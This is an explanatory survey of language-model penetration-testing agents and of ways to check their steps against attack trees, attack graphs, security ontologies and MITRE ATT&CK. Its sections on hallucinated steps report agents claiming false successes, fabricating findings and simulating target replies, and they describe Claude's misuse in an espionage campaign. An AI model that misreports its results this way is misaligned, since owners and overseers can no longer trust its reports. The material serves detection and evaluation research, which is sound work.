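# Checking the Reasoning of Offensive Security Agents Against Attack Graphs and Security Ontologies

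## Security-testing agents and the models that describe attacks

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, made to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines it as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". People have done this work by hand for decades. More recently, researchers have given parts, and sometimes all, of it to agents. These are language models that repeatedly choose an action, have it carried out and read the result.

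These agents sometimes invent steps, misread results or report successes that never happened. One proposed remedy is to compare an agent's actions with an explicit description of attacks kept outside the language model. Security engineers developed such descriptions before these agents existed, to help human defenders. They include attack trees, attack graphs, ontologies and catalogues of techniques, and each leaves out something needed to check an agent.

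A security test differs from a crime in that the system's owner has authorised it. Before the work starts, the owner and the tester agree on which systems the tester may test and how. NIST (2008), the US standards institute, calls the document that sets out the detailed guidelines and constraints for the test the rules of engagement. The scope is the set of systems and actions that the owner has authorised.

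Testers also differ in how much they know at the start. In a white-box test they have the source code and design documents, and in a black-box test they have only what the system exposes. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026), a review and large comparison of penetration-testing agents, covers only black-box tests. An agent in such a test begins without a map of the network.

### The agent loop

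In each pass through the loop, the language model receives a goal and a written record of everything so far, and it produces an action. Ordinary software runs that action against the target and adds the output to the record as text. The model never interacts with the target directly, so its only information about the target, beyond its training, comes from the record.

Many systems divide this work among several agents. Peng and colleagues found three functions in nearly all the designs they reviewed. Planning turns the goal into tasks and revises them when a route fails. Execution runs the tools. Summarising condenses the tools' output, which can run to many pages, to fit the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once.

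An early error does lasting damage because a false entry in the agent's record looks just like a true one. If an agent mistakes a failed login for a successful one, its next actions will fail because they depend on access it does not have. Having already recorded the login as successful, the agent may attribute those failures to a missing file or a broken tool. A summary of the record can make this worse by keeping the wrong conclusion and dropping the output that contradicted it.

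Peng and colleagues describe two ways that errors spread. Errors accumulate from step to step when agents work in a fixed sequence with no monitoring, and a single hallucination can send the whole system down what they call a "rabbit hole" when one planner directs everything. Current designs struggle with long chains of steps. On a challenge that required combining several weaknesses, only 16.67% of runs completed the chain. That figure includes runs that failed because the agents did not find the weaknesses, so it does not measure how many failures came from errors carried forward.

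### Attack trees

The oldest of these descriptions is the attack tree. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, made it widely known, though Jonathan Weiss of Bell Laboratories had already drawn very similar "threat trees". *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it on the branches below. In its main example, the goal is to open a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed improperly. Each of these can have branches of its own.

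An OR node needs only one of its children to succeed, while an AND node needs all of them. For example, to overhear the safe's combination, the attacker must listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the numbers. An analyst marks each leaf as possible or impossible, then works upwards to determine whether the attacker can reach the goal. With Schneier's illustrative values, two attacks on the safe are possible, cutting it open and bribing the owner.

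Numbers work the same way. If the leaves carry costs, then

- the cost of an OR node is the *minimum* of its children's costs;
- the cost of an AND node is the *sum* of its children's costs.

In the example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a bribe of $20,000. If the safe's owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because another branch is now the cheapest. The tree is good for working out the effects of changes like this. It is also reusable, since a tree for one encryption program can serve as a branch in the tree of any larger system that uses the program.

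The same example shows the weaknesses of attack trees. The tree contains only the attacks that its makers thought of, and Schneier concedes that they may have forgotten one. The values on the leaves also change over time. The more important weakness for an agent is that a basic attack tree does not show how far an attack has progressed, and an AND node does not specify the order of its children. Judging whether a particular action makes sense forty actions into a test requires a model that includes the attacker's current position.

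### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows the states an attacker can reach in a particular system and the steps that link them. Some versions have one node for each complete state of the network. MulVAL, the classic logic-based version, instead works with individual facts, such as "the attacker controls this machine", and derives new facts from existing ones.

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, wrote their model in Datalog, a logic language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. The facts come from several places. Scanners on each machine report its configuration and its known flaws, a public database supplies the effect of each flaw, and a firewall tool supplies the permitted connections. Administrators enter the accounts and the policy, that is, who may have access to which data. The rules, 24 of them, describe general methods of attack and the normal behaviour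 of the operating system. One rule covers movement through a network, and in simplified form it reads:

*can-reach(attacker, H2)* if *controls(attacker, H1)* and *network-allows(H1, H2)*

Under this rule, an attacker who controls one machine can send traffic to any machine that the first is allowed to contact. The engine applies all the rules until they produce no new conclusions. It then compares the attacker's possible access to data with the policy and counts any access that the policy does not expressly allow as a violation. The chain of rule applications behind a conclusion is the attack path. It has the ANDs and ORs of Schneier's trees, but the software builds it from facts about a real network.

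A trial on a network with seven hundred users showed the method's advantage over a list of flaws. The scanners reported four flaws on the workstations, but only one opened a path that broke the policy, because only someone who already had access to the machine could exploit the other three, and the organisation trusted its users. The administrators repaired that one flaw and could leave the others, whose repair would have required a restart. The method is also fast, as the engine took 15.8 seconds to analyse a simulated network of 2,000 machines on a desktop computer of the time.

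That speed depends on Ou and colleagues' assumption that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained. A derived fact therefore stays true, and the engine need not examine the order of events. The assumption is reasonable for a defender who asks about the worst case, but it fits a working agent less well. Connections drop, passwords change and machines restart, so an agent that had access to a machine ten minutes ago may not have it now.

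Coverage is a second limit. MulVAL could reason about 84% of the 202 formally described flaws for the Linux version its makers studied. It had no rules for flaws whose effect is to leak or alter data, because the public database did not specify which data was affected. A flaw that only leaks data would therefore never appear on an attack path, even if it leaked a password. Users can have the engine assume that a program has an undiscovered flaw and see what follows, but that flaw must also be of a type the rules cover.

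MulVAL relies on a scanner on every machine and the administrators' cooperation to collect its facts. A black-box agent has neither, so its attack graph must either come from the system's owner or be built from the agent's own findings, in which case the agent's mistakes may end up in the graph.

### Security ontologies

A security ontology is a formal vocabulary of security concepts and the relations allowed between them. It might define the classes "machine" and "credential" (a password, key or other proof of identity) and a relation "opens" that runs from a credential to a machine. Engineers use such a vocabulary to build a knowledge graph, in which the nodes are particular things and the edges are relations between them. *Enabling Transparent Cyber Threat Intelligence Combining Large Language Models and Domain Ontologies* (Cotti, Rula and colleagues, 2025) compares several ontologies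 built for different jobs. STIX is a format organisations use to exchange threat reports, and SEPSES is used to combine system logs. MALOnt has 33 types of entity and 27 types of relation.

The vocabulary is useful for checking because software can test a statement against it without relying on a language model's judgement. Cotti and colleagues had a language model turn log entries into small knowledge graphs, then ran each graph through a validator based on SHACL, a standard language for constraints on graphs. The validator tests whether the things in a graph have the right types and required properties, and whether each relation joins things it is allowed to join. If a graph failed, the software sent it back to the model for correction.

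The validator checks whether a claim has the right form, not whether it is true. It rejects a claim that a machine opens a credential, because that breaks the rules of the vocabulary, but it accepts a claim that a certain credential opens a certain machine even if that is false. *TACTIC-KG* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) notes that software that extracts knowledge graphs from written threat reports can invent statements that are perfectly coherent and therefore hard for automatic validation to find. Its system therefore includes a separate verifier, which looks for support in the source text and must reject anything plausible but unstated. The verifier is itself a language model, so it brings back some of the fallibility that the ontology was meant to remove.

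### MITRE ATT&CK

ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' observed tactics and techniques, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes tactics and techniques as its two main levels. A tactic is the attacker's goal, such as moving from one machine to another or staying in a system unnoticed. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the current version's section on company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

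The catalogue is authoritative because MITRE draws mostly on publicly reported incidents, along with some published offensive research, so the entries describe things that attackers do or are likely to do. Relying on these sources also leaves gaps. Strom and colleagues state that ATT&CK is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software and that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. A step missing from the catalogue may therefore be either nonsensical or new.

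ATT&CK also does not describe how an attack unfolds. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the tactics have no order and that a single intrusion may not include them all. The entries describe only loosely what a technique needs in order to work. In the 2020 revision of the design paper, the requirements on the target system are a free-text field, and an entry must state the minimum permission level only if the technique raises the attacker's privileges. A person can read and apply the free-text field, but software cannot compute with it the way MulVAL computes with a rule.

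The labels also change between versions. In April 2026, MITRE split the long-standing tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). A checker and an agent that use different versions could disagree about a step without either being wrong about the attack.

### General knowledge, local facts and learned models

These models use two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as "attackers log in with stolen credentials", holds across systems and changes slowly. Local knowledge, such as "this machine can reach that one", describes one network on one day. ATT&CK contains only general knowledge. An ontology is also general, although a knowledge graph built with it can hold local facts. MulVAL separates the two most clearly, with general knowledge in its rules and local facts in its data, and the rules rarely had to change when new vulnerabilities were discovered.

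General knowledge of attacks is enough for a check to detect a technique that does not exist. To detect a real technique proposed for a system where it cannot work, the check needs an accurate, up-to-date record of that system.

Attack graphs and security ontologies can both be called structured world models, which are explicit, machine-readable descriptions of what exists and which actions are possible, kept outside the language model. In machine learning, "world model" also commonly means a neural network's learned ability to predict how its surroundings will change, usually in response to an action. A language model trained on a lot of writing about networks has learned to do this to some extent, and an agent uses that ability whenever it guesses what a command will return.

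A learned model can make a prediction about a situation that nobody wrote down, which an attack graph cannot do. But the model's knowledge is spread over millions or billions of weights, so it has no entry for "W can reach F" that an engineer could look up, correct or delete. And if the learned model is the agent's own, it cannot provide an external check, because the verdict would depend on the same judgement that is being tested.

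### An example with three machines

A small invented network makes these differences concrete. It has three machines, W, F and D, and the agent's goal is to control D. At the start:

- The agent controls W.
- W can reach F, and F can reach D, but W cannot reach D.
- The agent holds a credential for F.
- The credential for D is on F.

Two rules apply. The agent can log in to a machine only if it has a credential for that machine and controls one that can reach it. Once the agent controls a machine, it can read the credentials on it.

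Only one route leads to D. The agent logs in to F from W, reads the credential for D, and logs in to D from F. At the start, a direct login from W to D fails because W has no connection to D and the agent lacks the credential. After the agent reads the credential, the missing connection still blocks a direct login.

An ATT&CK lookup does not flag the direct login, because using valid accounts is a well-documented technique. An ontology does not flag it either, because a login from one machine to another with a credential has the right form. A validator that tests only form would even accept the false statement "the credential for D is on W". Detecting the error requires a model that contains the local facts and the login rule.

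MulVAL's movement rule concludes that *the attacker* can reach a machine, without recording which machine the traffic would come from. After the agent has taken F, "the attacker can reach D" is true, so a checker that consulted only this conclusion would accept a login to D from W, which still cannot work. The omission is harmless for a defender who asks whether D is in danger.

### Advising, checking and limiting

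A developer who has such a model can put it to use in three ways.

The mildest use of the model is as advice. The software adds some of the model's content to the agent's record, such as techniques that suit the present stage or machines not yet explored, and the agent can ignore it. Advice that does not fit the target can do harm. Peng and colleagues removed the external knowledge bases from six agent systems, and three of them then scored markedly better on the same tests. One rose from 42 to 57 and another from 83 to 90. In the logs, retrieved material that did not match the target appeared to have steered the agents towards wrong ideas. The knowledge bases mostly held general knowledge, so the result is evidence against poorly matched advice but does not show how an accurate map of the target would have performed.

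Checking happens after the agent proposes a step or makes a claim. Separate software compares the step or claim with the model and passes or fails it. In the example, a checker with the local facts would fail the direct login to D. A checker can also make mistakes, either by passing a bad step (a false acceptance) or by blocking a good one (a false rejection). The developer must also decide what happens after a failed check. The software may let the agent try again, or it may stop the run and call a person.

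Limiting restricts which actions the agent can take. The software offers only the steps in the model, or blocks any others. This may be meant to keep the agent from wasting effort or to keep it within scope, but staying within scope has little to do with correct reasoning. For example, the login from W to F is a sound step, but the software should block it if the owner has not authorised any test of F.

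The harm a gap in the model does depends on which of these uses the developer has chosen. Suppose that W can reach D over a connection that nobody entered in the model. An agent that only receives advice from the model may still find the connection by chance. A checker would wrongly report an attempt to use it as an error. An agent confined to the steps in the model could not make the attempt, so the owner would not learn that the connection exists.

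## What counts as a hallucinated step

A checker can pass or fail an agent's steps only if someone has defined a bad step. Writers on security agents use "hallucination" for invented tool names, misread output and false reports of success, which makes the term too loose for this purpose. A more useful, narrower definition of a hallucinated step is a step or claim that rests on something that does not exist, does not hold or did not happen. Four kinds of error fit this definition, and a checker needs different information to detect each one.

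### Four kinds of error

An action's preconditions are what must be true before it can work, and its effects are what becomes true afterwards. In the three-machine example, where only F can reach D, control of W is a precondition of the login from W to F, and control of F is its effect. The four errors would look like this:

- A *naming error* refers to a thing that does not exist. The agent proposes a login to a machine called G, and the network has no G.
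- A *false fact* is an untrue statement about the target. The agent records that the credential for D is on W.
- A *failed precondition* is a real action in circumstances where it cannot work. The agent tries to log in to D directly from W.
- A *false success* is a claim that an action had an effect it did not have. D refuses the login, and the agent reports that it controls D.

Let *S* be the set of facts true of the target just before an action *a*, and *S′* the set just after it. The action has a failed precondition if any member of *pre(a)* is missing from *S*. A report of success is false if any effect it claims is missing from *S′*.

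A false success is also a false fact, but it deserves its own category because it usually ends the test, leaving no later step that could expose the mistake. An agent that wrongly records a working credential, by contrast, may find the mistake when the next login fails.

In *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), language models selected modules from Metasploit, a widely used library of ready-made attack software. They often made convincing naming errors, producing module names that had the right form but were not in the library, so the researchers compared each name with a list of 3,253 real ones. Some of the wrong choices were real modules meant for a different kind of target. Checking names against the list doesn't catch these errors, because the module exists but its preconditions are not met.

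*AttackPilot* (2025), which presents agents for attacking machine-learning services, reports that the agents invented action names, inputs such as paths to data files, and performance figures. Invented action names were a problem only with certain models, and using a stronger model reduced them. The agents invented performance figures when the real results were missing from the model's context, and recording the results explicitly made this less frequent. Developers can therefore reduce at least some false reports by improving the agent's record, without building a checker.

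A single factual error can make an attack fail even when the agent's plan is good. In one run that Peng and colleagues examined, the agent correctly worked out that it had to combine two weaknesses, but the attack failed because the agent had mistaken Python for PHP while gathering information.

### Counting false successes

False success is the easiest of the four errors to count, because test designers can plant a known answer. Each challenge in Peng and colleagues' comparison contains a secret string, called a flag, which an attacker should be able to read only after breaking in. The researchers compare what the agent submits with the flag they planted.

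The comparison covered 13 open-source agent systems and 2 baselines, which were commercial coding agents with simple instructions. Each attempted 22 web-security challenges twice, and all used the same language model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, in the main experiment. Experiments with other models and settings brought the total to more than 1,500 logs, which more than 15 researchers and students spent four months reading by hand. They had to read the logs because a false token is scored as a failure, the same as giving up.

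Eight of the 13 systems reported a false token at least once. The paper's detailed count lists only six systems, with 28 cases between them, or about a tenth of the 286 system-challenge pairs. The other two probably did so only after the researchers changed their language model.

In most of the cases, the system misread a string. For example, one challenge has an encoded string on its home page that decodes to a joke, "I'm a Script Kiddie", inside the same kind of curly brackets as a real token, and several systems submitted it. In other cases the fault was in the software around the model, which stops the run when it detects text in the format of a token. It reacted to a placeholder that the model had written in passing. In one such run the model had not treated the placeholder as the answer, so the system reported a false success even though the model had not hallucinated. A developer can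 fix a stopping rule like that, but Peng and colleagues think misread strings are hard to eliminate.

In one case, the agent carried out the right attack and, as a test, placed its own text on the target in the format of a token. The target displayed the text, and the agent mistook it for the real token. A checker that only searched the target's output for the string would have accepted it. To reject it, the checker would also need a record of what the agent had sent.

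Changing to stronger models did not end the problem. With Claude Opus 4.6, the best open-source system's score rose from 88 to 106 out of 130, but the system submitted a false token on the challenge with the joke, which it had not done with DeepSeek. Another system did the same with GPT-5.2. These cases are too few to tell whether the rate went up or down, but they show that a model can become much better at attacks and still make this mistake.

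*From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap between claimed and real success. It tested three agent systems on 20 tasks, each of which named a publicly known flaw and asked for specific evidence, such as the contents of a certain file. Each system attempted every task three times with each of two language models, for a total of 360 runs. The systems claimed success in 132 runs, and a manual audit confirmed 69 of them.

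Yu and colleagues also rejected results that the agent had guessed or obtained by a route unrelated to the named flaw, so some of the other 63 claims may have contained the right answer. Their separate labels for the causes of failure are closer to the definition of false success. In 49.8% of the 291 failed runs, the agent used a wrong test of success or accepted weak evidence. In one run, the server returned an error message and the agent carried on as though its command had worked.

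The effect of a stronger model depended on the system it ran in. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4.1, the share of failed runs with this fault fell from 32.1% to 6.7% in PentestGPT, where a person carries out the commands, but rose from 80.9% to 89.6% in EnIGMA, which runs without a person. Both models date from 2025, so the figures are better evidence that the fault exists than of how often the newest agents commit it.

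These errors are hard to spot from the tone of an agent's report. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that confidently announced a token whose text spelled "fake flag decoded" when its digits were read as letters. One of the two models it discusses hallucinated less often than the other, but tended to present its false conclusions as an orderly sequence of goal, method, tool and result, which made them look more legitimate.

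### Invented findings in reports

A real system has no planted token, so its owner has to judge the agent's written findings. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) surveys how such findings go wrong, though much of its evidence concerns models that read source code rather than agents that attack live systems. The failures it describes include repairs that fix nothing and old flaws presented as new. The closest to hallucinated steps are invented vulnerabilities, including attack paths whose parts do not connect and made-up entries in the public register of flaws.

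Ding and colleagues review one study in which models reported flaws in code that had none, and another in which renaming variables changed the models' verdicts, even though it doesn't affect what a program does. They conclude that the models respond to surface patterns that often accompany flaws. They also describe agents that misread or fabricate a security tool's output, so that a finding looks verified when it is not, but they say researchers have hardly studied this failure in security work.

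The survey distinguishes factual from logical hallucination. Suppose an agent looks up a program and correctly learns that its version has a known flaw. It then reports that the server is vulnerable, although the owner has switched off the affected feature. The conclusion is false even though everything the agent looked up was true. Looking things up reduces factual hallucination but does not prevent bad inferences from true facts. By the definitions used here, the agent's conclusion is a false fact about the target, and checking it against a general catalogue of flaws would not reveal the error.

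Ding and colleagues propose a measure of how well a report supports its claim. An expert or a program divides the claim into the *k* conditions that must all hold for it to be true, and counts the number *g* for which the report gives concrete evidence, such as a line of code or a record of the program running. The Deductive Coverage Score is then

*DCS = g / k*

A claim that an outsider can corrupt a program's memory might have four conditions: outside input reaches the program, the input arrives at a dangerous operation without effective filtering, an attacker can trigger the operation in realistic circumstances, and the space set aside for the input is too small. A report that gives evidence for two of the four scores 0.5. The score shows where support is missing but not whether the evidence is genuine, so an invented line of code would raise it until someone looked the line up.

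The work of looking things up falls on people. At cURL, an open-source program for transferring data, about 20% of the reports submitted to its bug bounty by mid-2025 were worthless AI-generated text and only about 5% were valid, according to the survey. cURL's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the bounty in January 2026. These figures cover only what people chose to submit, so they don't measure how often agents make errors.

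The same errors have appeared in a real attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and had it do 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", so the attackers had to validate everything it claimed. Some credentials it reported did not work, and some information it presented as a critical discovery was already public. Anthropic gives no counts, so we can't tell from this account how often the errors occurred.

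The claim about public information is hard to classify because the information may have been accurate, and the error lay in calling it a discovery. To catch this error, a checker would need to know what was already public, which a map of machines and credentials does not include.

Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of human testers who work with language models, found reports that omitted genuine results from earlier in a long test, as well as reports that overstated the outcome of an attack or credited a result to the wrong system. An omission is not a hallucination, because the agent has asserted nothing false. A checker can find omissions by comparing the report with a full record of the test, but not by examining only the claims in the report.

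### Guesses, repeats and lucky results

Some steps are hard to classify even with full information. Suppose an agent finds a server running an old version of a program, tries to exploit a known flaw in that version, and discovers that the owner has already patched it. One of the attack's preconditions was false, but the agent learned that by trying. A definition that counted every failed attempt as a hallucination would classify most penetration testing as hallucination.

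A better test is whether the agent treated the condition as settled. If it recorded that the server *might* have the flaw and then tested for it, the step relied on nothing false. Recording that the server *had* the flaw would introduce a false fact, and later actions that depend on the flaw would have failed preconditions.

A checker that sees only the proposed action cannot distinguish these two cases, so the agent's record has to mark which entries are guesses. PentestGPT v2, the agent Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, does something similar. It stores observations separately from hypotheses and scores the evidence for each. A login that worked scores 1.0, a plausible guess from a version number scores 0.5, and speculation scores 0.3. The checker also needs a verdict of "unknown" alongside true and false. If it used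 the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the model as false, it would reject the reasonable guess before the agent could test it.

Repeating a scan is usually wasteful, but the machine exists, the scan works and its result is true, so none of the four errors has occurred. Repeating it may even be right if a connection has dropped since the first scan. A repeat becomes a hallucinated step when the agent's record already shows that the action cannot work. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the agent retried a failed edit to a script after an explicit message not to repeat it, which is a failed precondition. Yu and colleagues found repeated mistakes in 66.7% of failed runs, but their category also covers repeated strategies and assumptions, so the figure does not give the number of hallucinated steps. A simple program that compares each action with earlier ones could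 catch exact repeats without a model of the network.

An agent can also take a correct step for a bad reason. It might log in from W to F because it believes F holds the payroll, when F does not. The login is still sound, and it lies on the only route to D. A checker should judge the step and the reason separately, passing the login and marking the payroll claim as a false fact. The claim still needs correcting because it stays in the record and may affect later decisions. The checker can judge the reason only if the agent states it and the model can represent it.

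Results raise the same problem. On a challenge involving a known flaw, Peng and colleagues attribute six of the successful runs to luck in constructing the attack. Someone measuring skill might discount these runs, but the system's owner would want to know about them because the weakness is real. However, an agent can also produce a correct token without any break-in. Peng and colleagues recount earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both its actions and the target's supposed replies in a single response, without contacting the target. This affected 38.4% of its runs on one older set of challenges, and some of the answers apparently came from its training data. A correct token obtained this way passes the token test, even though the attack it is supposed to prove never took place.

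### Failures that are not hallucinations

Many failures would remain even with a perfect check for hallucinated steps. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five agent systems, on targets that ranged from small web challenges to a company network of five machines. Two researchers classified the runs independently and settled their disagreements afterward. They attributed 42% of the failures to gaps in tools or knowledge and 58% to failures of planning and memory.

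Those categories were not designed to identify hallucinations, but the four definitions can be applied to them roughly:

| Cause of failure | Share of runs | Would a perfect check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% | Only if the agent named something that does not exist or could not work |
| Misread output or gap in knowledge | 16% | Misread output, yes; ignorance, no |
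| Forgotten information | 18% | Only if the agent then tried a step that could not work |
| Early commitment to one line of attack | 16% | No |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% | No |
| Failure to join the stages of an attack | 12% | Only if a later step lacked what it needed |

A checker could approve every step in some runs that fail. An agent may commit too early to one line of attack and take forty sound steps in a poor direction, or it may keep exploring, record only true facts and never attack. Together these two causes account for 28% of the failures.

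Forgetting is a subtler case because the agent asserts nothing false. Suppose it reads the credential for D and loses track of it twenty steps later. If it then tries to log in to D without the credential, a checker can block the attempt, but this does not recover the credential. A store of facts outside the language model could, and PentestGPT v2 has one. The same structured model may therefore be more useful as a memory than as a check.

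Missing tools and knowledge also call for a different remedy. Deng and colleagues improved results with two changes, neither of which involved checking for false claims. They gave one system the tool documentation it lacked, and the share of web challenges it completed rose from 27% to 38%. For the planning failures, they had agents estimate the difficulty of each line of attack, which reduced the rate of planning and memory failures from 58% to 27%.

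Failures of planning and memory make up a larger share of failures as attacks get longer. Gaps in tools and knowledge accounted for 68% of failures on web challenges, which typically took one to three steps. On the company network, where an attack took five to ten steps, 79% were failures of planning and memory. The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how many hallucinated steps agents recover from in successful runs.

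### The information each check needs

For errors that a check can catch, the difficulty is mostly in getting reliable information about the target. In a black-box test, much of the evidence reaches the checker through the agent, so the checker needs the tools' raw output rather than the agent's account of it.

| Kind of error | Information needed to detect it | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Naming error (tool or technique) | A complete and current list of real ones | A published catalogue or the tool's own index |
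| Naming error (machine or account) | An inventory of the target | The owner's records or a separate scan |
| False fact | The state of the target at the time of the claim | The owner's records or a fresh observation |
| Failed precondition | The action's preconditions, the current state of the target, and the access the agent has | Rules written in advance, with a record that software updates from raw tool output |
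| False success | The effect the action should have had, and evidence of it that the agent did not write | Raw logs of what the agent sent and received, a planted token, or a separate attempt to reproduce the result |

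## Checking a step against a catalogue of known techniques

The cheapest check on an agent needs no information about the target. Software takes the name of the technique that the agent proposes, looks it up in a catalogue such as ATT&CK, and fails the step if the name isn't there. A slightly stricter version also uses a table of which techniques may follow which. Let *K* be the set of techniques in the catalogue and *next(t)* the set that may follow technique *t*. If the agent has just used *t*, the checker passes a proposed technique *u* when

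*u ∈ K* and *u ∈ next(t)*

This rule uses no facts about the target, so the checker gives the same verdict on every network. A lookup accepts the impossible direct login from W to D in the three-machine example. The table would usually accept it too, since a login is a natural step after a scan. The checker would reject an invented technique such as "credential mirroring".

A wrong order in the table of permitted successors leads to false rejections. ATT&CK does not supply such a table because, according to MITRE, its tactics have no order, so whoever builds the table must add one. For example, the only sound route to D uses a login twice, first to F and then to D. A table that allowed logins only near the start of an attack would block the second login.

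### Techniques that exist but do not fit

An agent can record a technique that is in the catalogue but doesn't match what it did. ATT&CK has one entry for moving to another machine by using legitimate access to a remote service, and a separate entry for doing so by exploiting a flaw in the service. If an agent logs in to another machine with a valid credential but records the second technique, checking that the technique is in the catalogue won't catch the error.

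Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, tested both existence and fit. BEACON is not a security agent and attacks nothing. It reads written reports about past attacks and turns them into knowledge graphs, and it has to decide which ATT&CK techniques each report describes. It does this in four steps:

1. A language model divides the report into single actions, such as exploiting one service.
2. Ordinary software finds the passage that best matches each action, giving more weight to rare words. Because the software copies the passage from the report, the model cannot invent the evidence.
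3. The model proposes several techniques for each action, and the software drops any that are missing from the version of ATT&CK in use. This removes, for example, withdrawn techniques that the model remembers from its training data.
4. The model compares each remaining technique with its official definition and the passage. Its instructions tell it not to rely on its own knowledge and to score cautiously when the evidence is ambiguous.

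The researchers ran BEACON on 150 reports labelled by human experts. Of the techniques it accepted, 72.5% were correct (its precision), and it found 84.6% of the techniques the experts had marked (its recall). When the researchers removed the comparison with definitions, leaving only the lookup to filter proposals, precision fell by 42.8 points to about 30%, and recall rose by 8.5 points to about 93%. The comparison therefore removed most of the false acceptances, but it also rejected some correct techniques.

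The figure of seven in ten does not apply to security agents. BEACON is designed to collect several candidates per action to avoid missing the right one, and most of the extra candidates are bound to be wrong. An agent that names a single technique for each step would probably do better. In both cases, though, a lookup cannot distinguish a suitable technique from an unsuitable one.

Comparing a step with definitions is also a less independent check than a lookup. A lookup matches strings, but judging fit takes a language model, and in BEACON the same model proposes the techniques and judges them. The quality of the results depends on that model. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini lowered a score that combines precision and recall from 78.7 to 52.7. That score also covers the named entities and technical traces, such as IP addresses, that BEACON extracts, so it does not show how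 much worse the smaller model was at judging techniques.

Here, a name fits an action if it matches the action's description, even if the action cannot work. A definition check would correct the label on the login to F, but it would still pass the direct login from W to D, because that step matches the definition of a login with valid accounts.

### Rules for well-formed statements

An ontology allows a different test of a step's form. In the three-machine example, a rule in the constraint language SHACL might require every login to have exactly one source machine, one target machine and one credential. This rule would reject a login with no credential, but it would accept a login from W to D as soon as the agent filled in a credential, whether or not that credential opened D.

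*OntoLogX* (Cotti, Drago and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such rules work in practice. It tested a fuller version of the log-reading system described earlier, in which software sends invalid graphs back to the language model for correction. After three failed corrections, the software records an empty graph.

The researchers compared the results for 50 log entries with graphs that people made by hand. Claude Sonnet 4 with a plain prompt and the full system each violated only 0.8% of the SHACL constraints. However, only 33% of the statements from the plain prompt matched the human graphs, compared with 82% from the full system. Some unmatched statements may be true but expressed differently. Even so, the violation rate did not reflect the gap in how well the two sets of graphs matched the human ones.

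Most of that improvement came from showing the model similar worked examples, which alone raised the share of matching statements to 80%. The correction loop did little for this model. Adding it to a version with a fixed output format and no examples reduced violations from 1.2% to 0.9% and left the share of matching statements at 67%. The loop helped Mistral Large much more. In the fixed format, Mistral Large produced no usable graphs without the loop, but produced them for 95% of log entries with it. The validator is good at repairing malformed output, but it doesn't catch false statements that are well formed.

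### A fixed tree of thirty techniques

*Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest trial of a catalogue inside a penetration test. Nakano and colleagues compared their design with the original PentestGPT, in which the language model writes a task tree (a branching list of test tasks with their status) and revises it after each result. They replaced this tree with one they had written in advance, which the model could not change.

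The tree contains 30 ATT&CK techniques. It leaves out social engineering, cloud and hardware techniques, and anything an attacker does after gaining higher privileges. Each task has a description from ATT&CK, a status, a list of findings and a list of permitted next tasks. ATT&CK doesn't specify an order for its techniques, so the researchers based one on another group's framework and on the related techniques mentioned on each ATT&CK page.

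A test then runs as follows:

1. The language model writes commands for the current task, and a human tester runs them.
2. The model summarises the output and recommends whether to mark the task as complete. The model or the tester updates the status.
3. If the task is complete, program code retrieves the permitted next tasks, and the model picks one.
4. If the task has failed, which includes the case of five invalid commands, the code returns to the previous choice and leaves out the tasks that have already failed.

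Program code stores the state of the test throughout, so the model never has to reconstruct the tree from memory. The tree therefore limits the agent's actions as well as checking them, because the agent can choose only tasks on the list.

The researchers tested both designs on ten practice machines from HackTheBox, an online training platform. Four were easy, four medium and two hard, and together they had 103 subtasks. An attempt ended when the model gave three repetitive or unhelpful answers in a row.

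| Agent | Reported completion | Printed total of subtasks | Sum of the ten machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tree, Llama-3-8B | 71.8% | 69 | 75 |
| Fixed tree, Gemini-1.5 | 72.8% | 70 | 76 |
| Fixed tree, GPT-4 | 78.6% | 75 | 81 |
| Own tree, Llama-3-8B | 13.5% | 14 | 14 |
| Own tree, Gemini-1.5 | 16.5% | 17 | 17 |
| Own tree, GPT-4 | 75.7% | 72 | 78 |

The last two columns should agree, but they differ in four of the six rows, where the printed total is six lower than the sum of the results for the individual machines. The percentages for GPT-4 match the sums, while those for the other two models with the fixed tree each correspond to one subtask fewer. These discrepancies don't change the overall pattern, but they make the results for the individual machines the better ones to use.

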